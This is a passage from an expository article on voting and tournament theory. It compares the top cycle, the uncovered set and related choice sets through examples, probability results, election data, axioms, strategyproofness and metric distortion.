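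The member removed may be the Copeland winner. Moulin constructed a field of 13 in which one alternative beats nine weak opponents and loses to three strong ones. The strong ones beat each other in a cycle, and each also beats six of the weak alternatives. The first alternative has nine wins, the most in the field, and each strong one has eight. The uncovered set consists of these four, but the Copeland winner loses to the other three, so applying the uncovered set a second time removes it. Moulin also proved that with 12 or fewer alternatives, at least one Copeland winner always belongs to the top cycle of the uncovered set.

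The rule can be repeated until it removes no more alternatives, but Brandt and colleagues warn that rules built this way often lose monotonicity, the property that a chosen alternative stays chosen if one of its losses becomes a win. This is because an extra win for one alternative can change which others survive an early round, and so which are present in later rounds. They also describe a different remedy, the *minimal covering set*. This is the smallest group such that each outsider, if added to the group by itself, would be covered by some member. In the example it is {A, B, D} again. The economist Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has exactly one such group, and that it always lies inside the uncovered set.

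### The best way to play

After the eliminations, the game still has no single best choice, because A loses to D, D loses to B, and B loses to A. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player has to randomize. A *maximal lottery* is a probability mix of alternatives that no alternative beats on average. In the example, it gives A, B and D a probability of one third each.

| Opponent names | Result against A, B, D | Average points |
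|---|---|---|
| A | draw, loss, win | 0 |
| B | win, draw, loss | 0 |
| C | win, win, loss | 1/3 |
| D | loss, win, draw | 0 |
| E | win, loss, win | 1/3 |
| F | win, win, win | 1 |

No other lottery is maximal here. A lottery that sometimes picks C, E or F loses on average to this one, so no maximal lottery can include them. A lottery over A, B and D with unequal probabilities loses on average to at least one of the three. In the 1990s, Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton and, independently, David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan proved that every tournament has exactly one maximal lottery. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton called the alternatives with positive probability the *bipartisan set*. Researchers also use maximal lotteries to compare AI agents.

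The bipartisan set always lies inside the uncovered set. Suppose X covers Y, and a player's mix gives Y positive probability. A second player copies the mix but names X whenever the mix calls for Y. This change never worsens the second player's result, and it improves the result whenever the first player names Y. So the second player wins on average, which means the first player's mix loses on average to at least one alternative and is not maximal.

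The same argument applies to the alternatives that remain after the covered ones are removed, so applying the uncovered set repeatedly never removes a member of the bipartisan set. In the example, the iterated uncovered set and the bipartisan set are both {A, B, D}, but in general the bipartisan set can be smaller.

The probabilities do not measure strength, since A has four wins but gets the same one-third probability as B and D, who have three each. A's extra win does not raise its probability because it comes from A's results against C, E and F, whom a good opponent never names.

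## How much more does the uncovered set exclude?

The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle. Brandt and colleagues call one tournament solution a *refinement* of another if, in every tournament, it chooses only alternatives that the other also chooses. The uncovered set therefore excludes at least as many alternatives as the top cycle, but not necessarily many more. The difference depends on the kind of tournament.

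In both fields of 100 players, the top cycle contained all 100 and the uncovered set contained only three. When a field has a Condorcet winner, both sets contain only that winner, so they exclude the same players.

The uncovered set excludes few members of a small top cycle. If the top cycle has three members, they form a cycle, so all three are uncovered. If it has four, exactly three are uncovered, for the same reason that applying the rule to its own output removes exactly one member out of four. Outsiders don't affect this, because all four members beat them. Brandt and colleagues give an example in which W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. All four are in the top cycle, but X covers Y. If the top cycle has five members, the uncovered set can have three, four or five. It has four in the six-contestant example, and three if the cycle through A, B and D is reversed.

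### When every result is a coin toss

In the simplest model of a large tournament, a fair coin decides each result, so all tournaments are equally likely. If Y beat X, then Y covers X unless at least one of the other n − 2 players lost to X and beat Y. Each does so with probability 1/4, so the chance that none does is (3/4)<sup>n−2</sup>. The average number of pairs in which one player covers the other is therefore n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)<sup>n−2</sup>. This is about 4.5 pairs with 10 players, one pair with 20, and 0.001 with 50.

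As the number of players grows, the top cycle comes to include everyone even sooner. With 10 players it excludes somebody about 4% of the time, and with 20 players it does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tournaments.

Fey (2008) proved in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that as the number of alternatives grows, the probability that the top cycle and the uncovered set both contain every alternative approaches one. His proof also covers the Banks set, which refines the uncovered set. Scott and Fey (2010) extended the result to the minimal covering set in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*. The bipartisan set, by contrast, contains half the alternatives on average. Scott and Fey cite a formula by David Fisher and Richard Reeves, in which the probability that the bipartisan set has k members is 2<sup>−(n−1)</sup> times the number of ways to choose k alternatives from n if k is odd,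 and zero if k is even.

Political scientists tend to read these theorems as bad news, because a rule that keeps everybody does not help anyone choose. This complaint has more force when the results are majority votes, since each vote is then a decision in its own right and not a noisy measurement of something else. But if coin tosses decided the games, no player is better than any other, so it is right to keep everybody, whereas the bipartisan set drops half of them on luck alone.

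### Stronger and weaker players

*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) allows for differences in players' strength by letting each pair have its own win probability, anywhere between p and 1 − p, and assumes only that the games are independent. Even the weakest player therefore beats the strongest with probability at least p. The question is how low p can go before the top cycle and the uncovered set start to exclude players.

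For the top cycle, the floor can be very low. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the top cycle almost certainly contains everybody in a large field. A floor proportional to 1/n is not enough. Suppose the players have a true order of strength and the weaker player wins each game with probability c/n, where c is a constant. The strongest player then wins every game with probability about e<sup>−c</sup>, and the weakest loses every game with the same probability. In a large field, only these two outcomes matter in keeping the top cycle from containing everybody. Tomasz Łuczak and colleagues proved in 1996 that the chance it contains everybody approaches (1 − e<sup>−c</sup>)², which is 40% for c = 1 and 98.7% for c = 5.

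The minimum chance p must be much higher for the uncovered set to include everybody. Saile and Suksompong prove that it almost certainly does if p is at least c√(ln n/n) for some constant c above √2. If the players have an order of strength and no weaker player has more than a 0.6√(ln n/n) chance of beating a stronger one, the uncovered set almost certainly leaves somebody out. The table converts these formulas into chances of an upset. The formulas describe large fields, so the row for 100 players is only a rough guide.

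| Players | Top cycle contains everybody 98.7% of the time at | Uncovered set almost surely excludes somebody below | Uncovered set almost surely contains everybody above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.8% | 4.3% |

The uncovered set excludes more players because the weakest player can often reach the strongest through a long chain of wins but not through a chain of two. A long chain needs only two upsets, one where the weakest player beats somebody and one where somebody beats the strongest, since ordinary wins can usually connect them. With 1,000 players and a 1% chance of an upset, the weakest player wins about ten games and the strongest loses about ten, so a long chain almost certainly exists. In a chain of two wins, the same intermediary must lose to the weakest player and beat the strongest. The chance of that is p² for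 each possible intermediary, here one in 10,000, so the expected number of such intermediaries is only about 0.1.

The logarithm appears because every pair of players must pass the two-win test. One player fails to reach another in two wins with probability at most about e<sup>−p²n</sup>, and there are nearly n² ordered pairs. The expected number of failures goes to zero once p²n exceeds 2 ln n, which gives the constant √2.

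Suppose 20 teams in a sports league each play one another once, and the better team wins 70% of the time. The top cycle then excludes at least one team in only about one season in 250, but an average season has almost six pairs in which one team covers the other.

A theorem about whether a set contains everybody doesn't measure how many it excludes, so an uncovered set that drops one team out of 1,000 counts as selective. Saile and Suksompong also simulated 10,000 tournaments for each setting they tried, but again recorded only how often each set contained everybody. In one series, they made the stronger player's advantage grow with the gap in rank, from almost nothing between neighbours to a maximum between first and last. Both sets came to include everybody as the field grew, even when the last player had no chance against the first. Most pairs in such a field are close enough in rank for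 upsets to be common.

### Simulated voters

When each voter ranks all the candidates, the pairwise results are correlated, because a candidate ranked high on many ballots has an advantage over every rival. If many voters each rank the candidates at random, with all orders equally likely, a candidate who beats one rival has about a 61% chance of beating any other given rival, compared with 50% if a separate coin toss decided each pair.

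The top cycle still rarely excludes anyone when there are few voters and many candidates. Berchenko and Liu fix the number of voters and let the number of candidates n grow. The chance that the top cycle leaves anybody out shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with three voters and n<sup>−2/3</sup> with five. When it does leave somebody out, it is usually because one candidate beat everybody or one lost to everybody. Sizes in between are very rare. For three voters, the chance of a top cycle with exactly three members shrinks like n<sup>−3/2</sup>, and the chance of one containing half the field falls exponentially.

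In *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, Seedig (2015) compared the sizes of a dozen choice sets in simulated elections with 51 voters and between 5 and 30 candidates, averaging over 100 elections per setting. Some simulated voters ranked the candidates at random. Others ranked them by distance in a two-dimensional space, copied one another, or reported a shared ranking with errors. As a baseline, he used a crude rule that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and every candidate otherwise.

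The top cycle hardly improved on the baseline, but the uncovered set did much better. With at least ten candidates, it excluded at least 75% of them on average under every reasonable model in which individual voters had consistent rankings, even when those rankings were random. The size of the choice set varied widely around these averages, because many of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner and so a choice set of one. The other rules Seedig tested, all stricter than the top cycle, chose sets of such similar size that he advises choosing between the rules on other grounds.

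### Elections, polls and races

In real elections, the two sets are usually the same single candidate. Besides the American and Scottish elections counted earlier, *BallotRank* reports on 328 Australian mayoral and state legislative elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner. Seedig examined 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found a Condorcet winner in all but nine. In those nine, the uncovered set had at most four members, although the largest of the nine tournaments had 242 alternatives.

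When a real election has no Condorcet winner, the top cycle is often a cycle of three, and then the uncovered set contains the same three candidates. In the 2021 election for Minneapolis's second ward, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat the other two candidates. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 council election in West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, the top cycle was also a cycle of three, out of eight candidates.

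A rare exception appears in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023), a study of how to check election results from a sample of ballots. Its Byron dataset has 32 candidates and no Condorcet winner. Confirming that the top cycle dominates everyone else takes 112 pairwise checks, one for each pairing of its four members with the 28 other candidates. Unless two of the four tied, the uncovered set must have three members, one fewer than the top cycle.

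Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of collective ranking. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds one in 86% of a large collection of elections. In another 8%, some alternative is unbeaten but tied with another. In the remaining 6% or so, every alternative loses to another, so there is a cycle at the top. Among rankings of cities, only 37% have a Condorcet winner, and another 28% have an alternative that is unbeaten but tied. The collection also includes the Tour de France, treating each stage as a voter who ranks the riders. In 15% of those contests, the best placed rider is unbeaten but tied.

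A Condorcet winner also seems more likely when there are more voters. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* page cites a study by Andrew Myers, who runs the online polling service that *BallotRank* also took its polls from. In that study, 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300 votes.

### Why elections do not look like coin tosses

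Part of the explanation is that a large electorate turns a slight lean into a near certainty. Suppose each voter independently prefers X to Y with probability 55%. With 51 voters, X beats Y about 76% of the time. With 1,001 voters, X fails to win less than once in 1,000 elections. Large electorates therefore push the chance of an upset down towards the range in which the two sets start to exclude candidates. A league in which each pair meets once doesn't reduce the chance of an upset in this way, which is why the random models fit sport better than politics.

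But a large electorate would not prevent cycles if voters disagreed in unrelated ways. In partisan elections, however, voters largely fall on a left-right spectrum, according to the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government. If every voter prefers candidates closer to their own position on that spectrum, the candidate nearest the median voter beats each of the others. The median voter and everyone on the other side of the median from a rival prefer the candidate nearest the median.

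The coin-toss model includes none of this. Fey points out that large random tournaments are generally inconsistent with voters who judge alternatives by distance. His theorem describes a typical tournament, but elections produce a small, atypical selection of tournaments.

### Positions in a policy space

The two sets differ much more when policy has two dimensions, such as taxes and immigration, than they do on a line. In the standard model, each voter has an *ideal point* in the plane and prefers positions closer to it, and any point in the plane may be proposed. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner almost never exists in this model. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is none, the top cycle is almost always the entire space, and in 1979 he extended the result to more general preferences.

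For example, suppose three voters' ideal points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the initial policy is at its centre. The policy and its mirror image across one side are equally far from the two voters at the ends of that side. A proposal just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both voters, so it wins by two votes to one. Repeating this across the second side, then the third, and then going around again moves the policy three side lengths from the centre after six votes. Each further round of three votes adds about one and a half side lengths.

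A majority supported every step, yet all three voters prefer the starting position to the one they reached. A chain of six wins connects the remote position to the centre, so the top cycle cannot exclude it. Whoever controls the order of the votes can, in principle, lead the committee to any position.

The uncovered set prevents this, because a long chain is not enough to put a position in it. A line is a *median line* if at least half of the ideal points lie on it or to one side, and at least half lie on it or to the other side. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that every median line touches or crosses. McKelvey showed in 1986 that if the yolk has centre c and radius r, every uncovered position lies within 4r of c.

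The proof relies on the fact that, with an odd number of voters, a position x beats any position y that is more than 2r farther from c than x is.

- The line halfway between x and y separates the voters who prefer x from those who prefer y. Its distance from c is (b² − a²)/2d, where a and b are the distances of x and y from c and d is the distance between x and y.
- Since d is at most a + b, that distance is at least (b − a)/2, which is more than r. The centre c is on x's side of the line.
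- The median line parallel to it passes within r of c, so it too lies on x's side. At least half of the ideal points, and so a majority, lie on that median line or beyond it, and all of those voters prefer x.

The centre c covers any position y more than 4r away from it. The centre beats y, and anything that beats the centre must lie within 2r of it. Any such position is more than 2r closer to c than y is, so it also beats y.

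For the three voters in the triangle, the yolk is the inscribed circle, with a radius of about 0.29. The bound of 4r is about 1.15, which reaches well outside the triangle. The triangle itself is a better bound here, because for any position outside it, some position in the triangle is closer to all three ideal points and so covers the outside position. The yolk is more useful for large electorates. If the voters are spread evenly around a centre, every median line passes close to that centre and the yolk is small. If all the median lines meet at one point, r is zero and only that point, the Condorcet winner, is uncovered.

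The bound also shows that the uncovered set rules out remote positions but does not pick a point within the central region, where majority preferences still cycle. Fey cites Philippe De Donder's simulations of voting on redistributive taxes, in which the uncovered set and the bipartisan set both gave sharp predictions.

### Committees in the laboratory

The political scientists William Bianco, Michael Lynch, Gary Miller and Itai Sened tested whether real groups end up in this region. They first reanalyzed other researchers' committee experiments, then ran their own, published in 2008. Each participant received an ideal point on a plane, and groups chose a position by majority rule, either with five people at linked computers or with 35 using paper. Because no simple formula gives the uncovered set in a plane, the researchers estimated it by comparing positions on a fine grid.

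The outcomes fell overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set. When the researchers moved the ideal points, the uncovered set shifted and the outcomes moved with it. The groups did not settle on one stable position. Majorities kept replacing one proposal with another, but within a limited area, and no group wandered off the way the triangle example allows.

This is good evidence against the idea that majority rule can lead to any outcome, but weaker evidence that covering is the reason. The uncovered set is central, and people who want a fair compromise would also choose central positions. Moving the ideal points does not fully separate the two explanations, since the fair compromise moves too. The test is also easier to pass when outcomes *near* the set count as successes, or when the set is large. A sharper test would use ideal points for which the obvious compromise is covered.

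## What does each set guarantee about its choices?

The uncovered set excludes more alternatives than the top cycle, which is an advantage only if the additional exclusions are justified. Social choice theorists study such questions with *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy in every tournament.

### Extra wins

Both sets are monotonic, so a chosen alternative stays chosen when one of its losses becomes a win and nothing else changes. A member X reaches every other alternative through a chain of wins, and a shortest chain from X never returns to X, so it doesn't use X's losses. Turning a loss into a win therefore leaves these chains intact, both for the top cycle, which allows chains of any length, and for the uncovered set, which limits them to two wins.

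Monotonicity protects only the alternative that improves. If A had beaten D in the six-contestant example, A would be the Condorcet winner and everyone else would drop out of both sets. Brandt and colleagues consider monotonicity one of the weakest conditions of its kind, but a ranking built by repeated choice does not automatically satisfy it.

### Removing contestants who were not chosen

A tournament solution is *stable* if, for any two fields that both contain a certain group, it chooses that group from both fields if and only if it chooses that group from the two fields combined. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) split stability into two requirements in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*. Removing unchosen alternatives must not change the choice, and merging two fields that give the same choice must not change it either.

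The top cycle is stable, which means it stays the same when some outsiders leave or when two fields with the same top cycle merge. In both cases, its members still beat every outsider. No smaller group can replace it, because a group that beat the rest of the top cycle would also beat every outsider, and so would already have been the top cycle of the original field. Applying the top cycle to its own output removes nobody for the same reason.

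The uncovered set fails the first requirement. E is not in it, but if E withdraws, C loses its place because C reached B only through E. An organiser who invites the uncovered set to a final would have to decide whether C still qualifies after E withdraws.

Removing excluded alternatives can shrink the uncovered set but cannot add anything to it. Each excluded alternative is covered by some member of the uncovered set, and that member still covers it after other excluded alternatives are removed. Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, calls this guarantee the weak superset property.

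### Clones

Alternatives in a group are *clones* if they all have the same results against every alternative outside the group. A tournament solution is *composition-consistent* if choosing among groups of clones, and then within each chosen group, gives the same result as choosing from all the alternatives at once.

Suppose D enters the example twice, as D1 and D2. Both beat A, E and F, both lose to B and C, and D1 beats D2. Any sensible rule would choose D1 over D2. But the top cycle includes both, because D2 beats A, A beats B, and B beats D1. The uncovered set includes D1 but not D2, because D1 covers D2.

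The sets differ here because the uncovered set only allows chains of at most two wins. D1 beats every outsider that D2 beats, so a chain from D2 that leaves the group cannot get back to D1 in its second win, though it can in its third. The uncovered set is composition-consistent in every tournament. The top cycle has the weaker property that results among the clones never affect which outsiders it chooses or whether it chooses at least one clone.

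Adding clones of one contestant never changes whether another is in the top cycle or the uncovered set, but it can change the Copeland winner. A was the sole Copeland winner, but with three copies of D in the field, B and C have five wins each and A still has four, although no result between the original contestants has changed.

### When every voter agrees

If the results come from ballots, we can also test whether a tournament solution is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that it never chooses an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers. Suppose there are three voters and four alternatives, written in lower case to distinguish them from the six contestants.

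- Voter 1 ranks them b, c, d, a.
- Voter 2 ranks them c, d, a, b.
- Voter 3 ranks them a, b, c, d.

The top cycle can include an option even when every voter prefers another one to it. Suppose three voters all prefer c to d, and by two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c and d, and c and d both beat a. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, so the top cycle contains all four options. But c beats d and also beats a, the only option d beats, so c covers d and the uncovered set is {a, b, c}.

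The uncovered set always leaves out an option Y if every voter prefers another option X to it. X beats Y, and any voter who prefers Y to Z also prefers X to Z, so X beats every option that Y beats and therefore covers Y.

Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved in 2014 that a tournament solution is Pareto-optimal exactly when it always chooses from the uncovered set. If a rule chooses Y when X covers Y, McGarvey's construction can be adapted to produce the same pairwise results from voters who all prefer X to Y, so the rule is not Pareto-optimal.

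- For each other alternative Z, covering leaves three possibilities. X and Y both beat Z, both lose to Z, or X beats Z and Z beats Y. In each case some ranking of the three agrees with the results and has X above Y.
- One voter puts those three first in that order, and a second voter puts them last in the same order. They rank everyone else in opposite orders, so their other preferences cancel.
- For each pair that includes neither X nor Y, two voters do the same with that pair. They keep X directly above Y while reversing everything else.

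Every result stays the same, but every voter prefers X to Y, so the rule has broken the condition. The recipe would fail only if Y beat some Z that beat X, which cannot happen when X covers Y.

In elections, X therefore covers Y exactly when the majority relation is consistent with every voter preferring X to Y. A rule that uses only this relation has to exclude E in the example to avoid any risk of choosing an option that every voter likes less than A, even if some voters actually prefer E to A.

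Brandt and Lederer consider the top cycle's failure tolerable because unanimous preferences are rare in large electorates and most real elections have a Condorcet winner. That defence is weaker for a panel of three judges. The problem doesn't arise in sport, because there are no voters.

### Conditions that single out each set

A rule satisfies *expansion* if an alternative chosen from each of two fields is also chosen from the combined field. Moulin proved in 1986 that the uncovered set is the smallest tournament solution that satisfies expansion and chooses the winner from every pair.

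The uncovered set satisfies expansion because an alternative that reaches everyone in each of two fields within two wins also does so in the combined field. No smaller rule satisfies expansion if it also ignores names and chooses the winner of each pair. If an uncovered alternative X beat an opponent Y, such a rule chooses X from the pair. If Y beat X, then X beat some Z that beat Y, so the three form a cycle and the rule must choose all of them. The rule therefore chooses X from a small field containing each opponent, and by expansion it must choose X from the whole field.

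For example, C belongs to a cycle with A and D and to another with B and E, and it beat F. A rule that satisfies expansion must therefore choose C, although the bipartisan set excludes it. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) proves similar theorems for versions of the uncovered set that allow ties.

Georges Bordes characterized the top cycle in 1976 with a more demanding condition. If X is chosen from a field that contains Y, and Y is chosen from a larger field, then X must also be chosen from the larger field. The top cycle is the smallest rule that satisfies this condition and chooses the winner from every pair. Any such rule must choose at least one alternative, and it must also choose every alternative that beats a chosen one. Repeating this step adds the whole top cycle, as in the procedure that adds whoever beats a member.

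Bordes's condition requires E to be chosen because E beat B and B is chosen, but expansion allows E to be left out. Anyone who finds it odd that one good result should earn a place has a reason to reject Bordes's condition, and with it the best argument for the top cycle as a measure of merit. The top cycle's other characterization is based on what voters can gain by lying.

### Can a voter gain by lying?

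In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied voting rules that always name a single winner. They proved that if three or more alternatives can win, some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting preferences, unless the rule always follows one voter's ballot. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that choose sets. To ask whether misreporting helps a voter under those rules, we first have to define when a voter prefers one set to another, and there are two common definitions.

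- In Jerry Kelly's comparison, a voter prefers one set to another if everything in the first is at least as good as everything in the second. This suits a voter who has no idea how the final winner will be picked from the set.
- In the comparison named after Peter Fishburn, alternatives in both sets count for less. Whatever is only in the new set must be better than everything in the old one, and everything in the new set must be better than whatever is only in the old one. This suits a voter who expects a chairperson with unknown preferences to pick the winner.

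For a voter who ranks a above b above c, {a} is better than {a, b} by either standard. Only Fishburn's comparison ranks {a, b} above {a, b, c}, and neither ranks {b} against {a, c}. A rule is *strategyproof* under one of these comparisons if no voter can get a set they prefer, by that comparison, by submitting a false ballot. Fishburn's comparison ranks more pairs of sets, so it gives voters more ways to gain and makes strategyproofness harder to achieve.

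The uncovered set fails Fishburn's test. Suppose E beat B by a single vote, and one voter in that majority ranks the contestants A, D, E, B, C, F. If this voter swaps E and B on the ballot, B beats E and no other result changes. C no longer reaches B, so the uncovered set goes from {A, B, C, D} to {A, B, D}. The voter gains in Fishburn's sense because the only contestant removed is C, their least favorite of the four. It is not a gain in Kelly's sense, because the new set contains B and the old one contained A, whom the voter prefers to B.

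The same lie doesn't pay under the top cycle. It removes E, whom this voter honestly prefers to both B and C.

Brandt and Lederer explain why a voter can't gain by lying under the top cycle. Suppose the top cycle is Y when the voter is honest and X when the voter lies, and the voter prefers X to Y in Fishburn's sense.

- If X is a smaller part of Y, the voter honestly ranks all of X above the rest of Y. Going back to the honest ballot can only help X's members against the rest, so they beat the rest under honest voting as well. X was then already a dominant set, and Y was not the smallest.
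- If X contains newcomers, the voter honestly ranks them above all of Y, so the lie cannot have helped them. Y's members still beat the newcomers after the lie. X also beats everyone outside it, so all of Y must lie inside X. Y is then a smaller dominant set, and X is not the top cycle.

They also prove that no group of voters can profit by lying together. Their main theorem covers all rules that use only the size of each pairwise majority, give the same answer when every voter is duplicated, and can produce any set as the outcome for some ballots. Among these rules, only the top cycle is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense. A strategyproof rule of this kind therefore cannot depend on the size of majorities, even though the conditions allow it to.

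Even without the requirement that every set be possible, a strategyproof rule must always choose a dominant set if it treats alternatives alike and can choose each one alone. The example has only two dominant sets, {A, B, C, D, E} and the whole field. Both contain E, which a Pareto-optimal tournament solution can never choose, so no tournament solution can be both strategyproof and Pareto-optimal. Brandt and Geist had already proved this with the help of a computer, for strategyproofness in Fishburn's sense. If there are no ties, the conflict arises only with five or more alternatives, because with four or fewer the uncovered set is both strategyproof and Pareto-optimal.

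With full ballots, one can first remove every alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative, and then take the top cycle of the rest. Brandt and Lederer note that this rule is both Pareto-optimal and strategyproof, but that it is not strategyproof if the two steps are reversed. In the three-voter example, the rule removes d and chooses a, b and c. It needs more than majority margins, because a unanimous 3–0 vote has the same margin as a 30–27 vote.

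Both sets are strategyproof in Kelly's weaker sense if voters rank the alternatives strictly. Brandt proved that every monotonic and stable tournament solution has this property. So does every solution that always contains a monotonic and stable one and chooses only the Condorcet winner when there is one. The uncovered set isn't stable, but the result applies to it because it contains the bipartisan set, which is monotonic and stable. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* shows that if ballots may rank alternatives as equal, no rule based on the majority relation can be strategyproof in this sense and also allow each alternative to win alone.

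### How far a chosen candidate can be from the best

Another kind of guarantee limits how bad a choice can be. In the *metric distortion* model, voters and candidates are points in some space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. A rule chooses a winner using only the ballots or the pairwise results. Its *distortion* is the worst possible ratio between the winner's total distance from all voters and the lowest total distance of any candidate.

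Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, note that if a majority prefers X to Y, the total distance from the voters to X is at most three times their total distance to Y. Suppose instead that X beats Z and Z beats Y. Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proved in 2015 that the right factor is then five, lower than the nine obtained by applying the first bound twice. Let D be the distance from X to Y, and z the distance from Z to Y.

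- Voters who prefer Z to Y are at least z/2 from Y.
- Voters who prefer X to Z are at least (D − z)/2 from Y, since D is at most their distance to X plus their distance to Y, and X is no farther from them than Z.
- Voters with both preferences are at least D/2 from Y, which is the sum of the other two bounds.

An uncovered candidate's average distance from the voters is at most five times the minimum. If X is uncovered and Y is any other candidate, X either beats Y or beats some Z that beats Y. At least half the voters hold each preference, so the average voter is at least D/4 from Y, where D is the distance between X and Y. X is at most D farther from any voter than Y is, so its average distance is at most five times Y's.

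The top cycle has no such fixed limit. *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) extended the bound to longer chains of wins. With simple majorities, the bound is 2k + 1 for a candidate k wins away. An example with two equally large blocs of voters shows that the factor can grow this much.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first bloc | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
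| Distance from the second bloc | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Voters who are equally far from two candidates rank the higher number first. Neighbouring candidates then tie, and one extra voter, equally far from all the candidates, breaks each tie in favour of the higher number. The lower number wins every other contest. If the table is extended to 100 candidates, the results match those of the earlier field of 100 players, where only neighbours produced upsets. With large enough blocs, candidate 100's total distance from the voters is almost 199 times candidate 1's, yet both are in the top cycle. The uncovered set contains only candidates 1, 2 and 3.

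With three candidates, the same example is a cycle, and a rule that uses only the pairwise results cannot distinguish the candidate farthest from the voters overall from the other two. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) concludes that no deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee a factor below five. Choosing any uncovered candidate therefore gives the best guarantee such a rule can have.

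Knowing the size of each majority allows better guarantees. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) re-derives the factor of five and a bound of about 4.24 for a weighted version of the uncovered set. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, lowered the best known guarantee for rules using only majority sizes to about 3.83 and proved that no such rule can get below about 3.18 without randomizing. With full rankings, the best possible guarantee is exactly 3. Ranked Pairs and Schulze, two well-known methods, also use majority sizes and always choose from the top cycle, but Kempe proved that their distortion grows like the square root of the number of candidates.

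All these figures are worst cases, calculated with the voters placed wherever they make the choice look worst. They are a poor guide to a typical election, and they rest on the assumption that a candidate's total distance from the voters is the right measure of how well the candidate serves them.

### The price of a finer set

The uncovered set is the smallest rule that satisfies expansion, so any rule that excludes more alternatives violates it. Some of these smaller rules are also hard to compute.

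The *Banks set*, named after the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, consists of the top alternative from every group that has no cycle but would have one if any other alternative were added. In the example, C is the top alternative of the group C, D, E, F. This group qualifies because adding A would create a cycle with C and D, and adding B would create one with C and E. The Banks set here is {A, B, C, D}, the same as the uncovered set, though in larger fields it can be smaller.

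It is easy to find one member by going through the alternatives in any order and keeping each one that beats everything kept so far. The last one kept is a member. Going from F back to A, for example, keeps F, E, D and C, then rejects B, who lost to E, and A, who lost to D. Finding all the members is harder, because the number of groups can grow exponentially. Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a given alternative is a member is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

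The *tournament equilibrium set*, which Schwartz proposed in 1990, discounts losses to weak opponents. An alternative's serious challengers are the ones the rule selects when applied to just the alternatives that beat it. A group is *retentive* if it contains the serious challengers of all its members. The rule chooses the members of every retentive group that contains no smaller retentive group. In the example, D lost to B and C, but B beat C, so B is D's only serious challenger. Likewise, A is B's only serious challenger, and D is A's. The rule chooses {A, B, D}, leaving out C even though C beat D.

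The definition refers to itself, so computing the set can mean solving a long series of smaller tournaments. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, proved that deciding membership is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder. Schwartz conjectured that there is always just one smallest retentive group, which would have made the rule monotonic and stable. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues give a counterexample with 24 alternatives, so the rule has neither property, although such counterexamples appear to be extremely rare.

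Two finer sets, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of alternatives. Both pass all four of the basic tests, and no other stable tournament solution refines the bipartisan set. However, both fail expansion and lack the top cycle's protection against lying in Fishburn's sense.

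| Rule | Monotonic | Stable | Composition-consistent | Pareto-optimal | Strategyproof (Fishburn) | Finding all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | yes | yes | weakly | no | yes | polynomial time |
| Uncovered set | yes | no | yes | yes | no | polynomial time |
| Copeland winners | yes | no | no | yes | no | polynomial time |
| Minimal covering set | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | polynomial time |
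| Bipartisan set | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | polynomial time |
| Banks set | yes | no | yes | yes | no | NP-hard |
| Tournament equilibrium set | no | no | yes | yes | no | PSPACE-hard |

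## How can the two sets be turned into a ranking?

Both sets pick out a leading group and leave everyone else unranked, but a league table or a waiting list for a job has to place everyone. The simplest solution is to apply the rule repeatedly. The first set chosen is the top tier, the set chosen from those who remain is the second tier, and so on until nobody is left. The procedure takes its name from Bouyssou (2003), *Monotonicity of ‘ranking by choosing’*, which also gives the fullest account of its faults.

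In the six-contestant example, the top cycle gives the tiers {A, B, C, D, E} and {F}. The uncovered set gives {A, B, C, D} as the first tier. Only E and F remain, and E beat F, so the second tier is {E} and the third is {F}.

### Tiers from the top cycle

Every contestant in a top-cycle tier beat every contestant in every lower tier. If X is in a higher tier than Y, then Y was still in the field when the procedure chose X's tier. That tier was the top cycle of the field, so its members beat everyone outside it, including Y. The tiers therefore have a strict order that no result contradicts.

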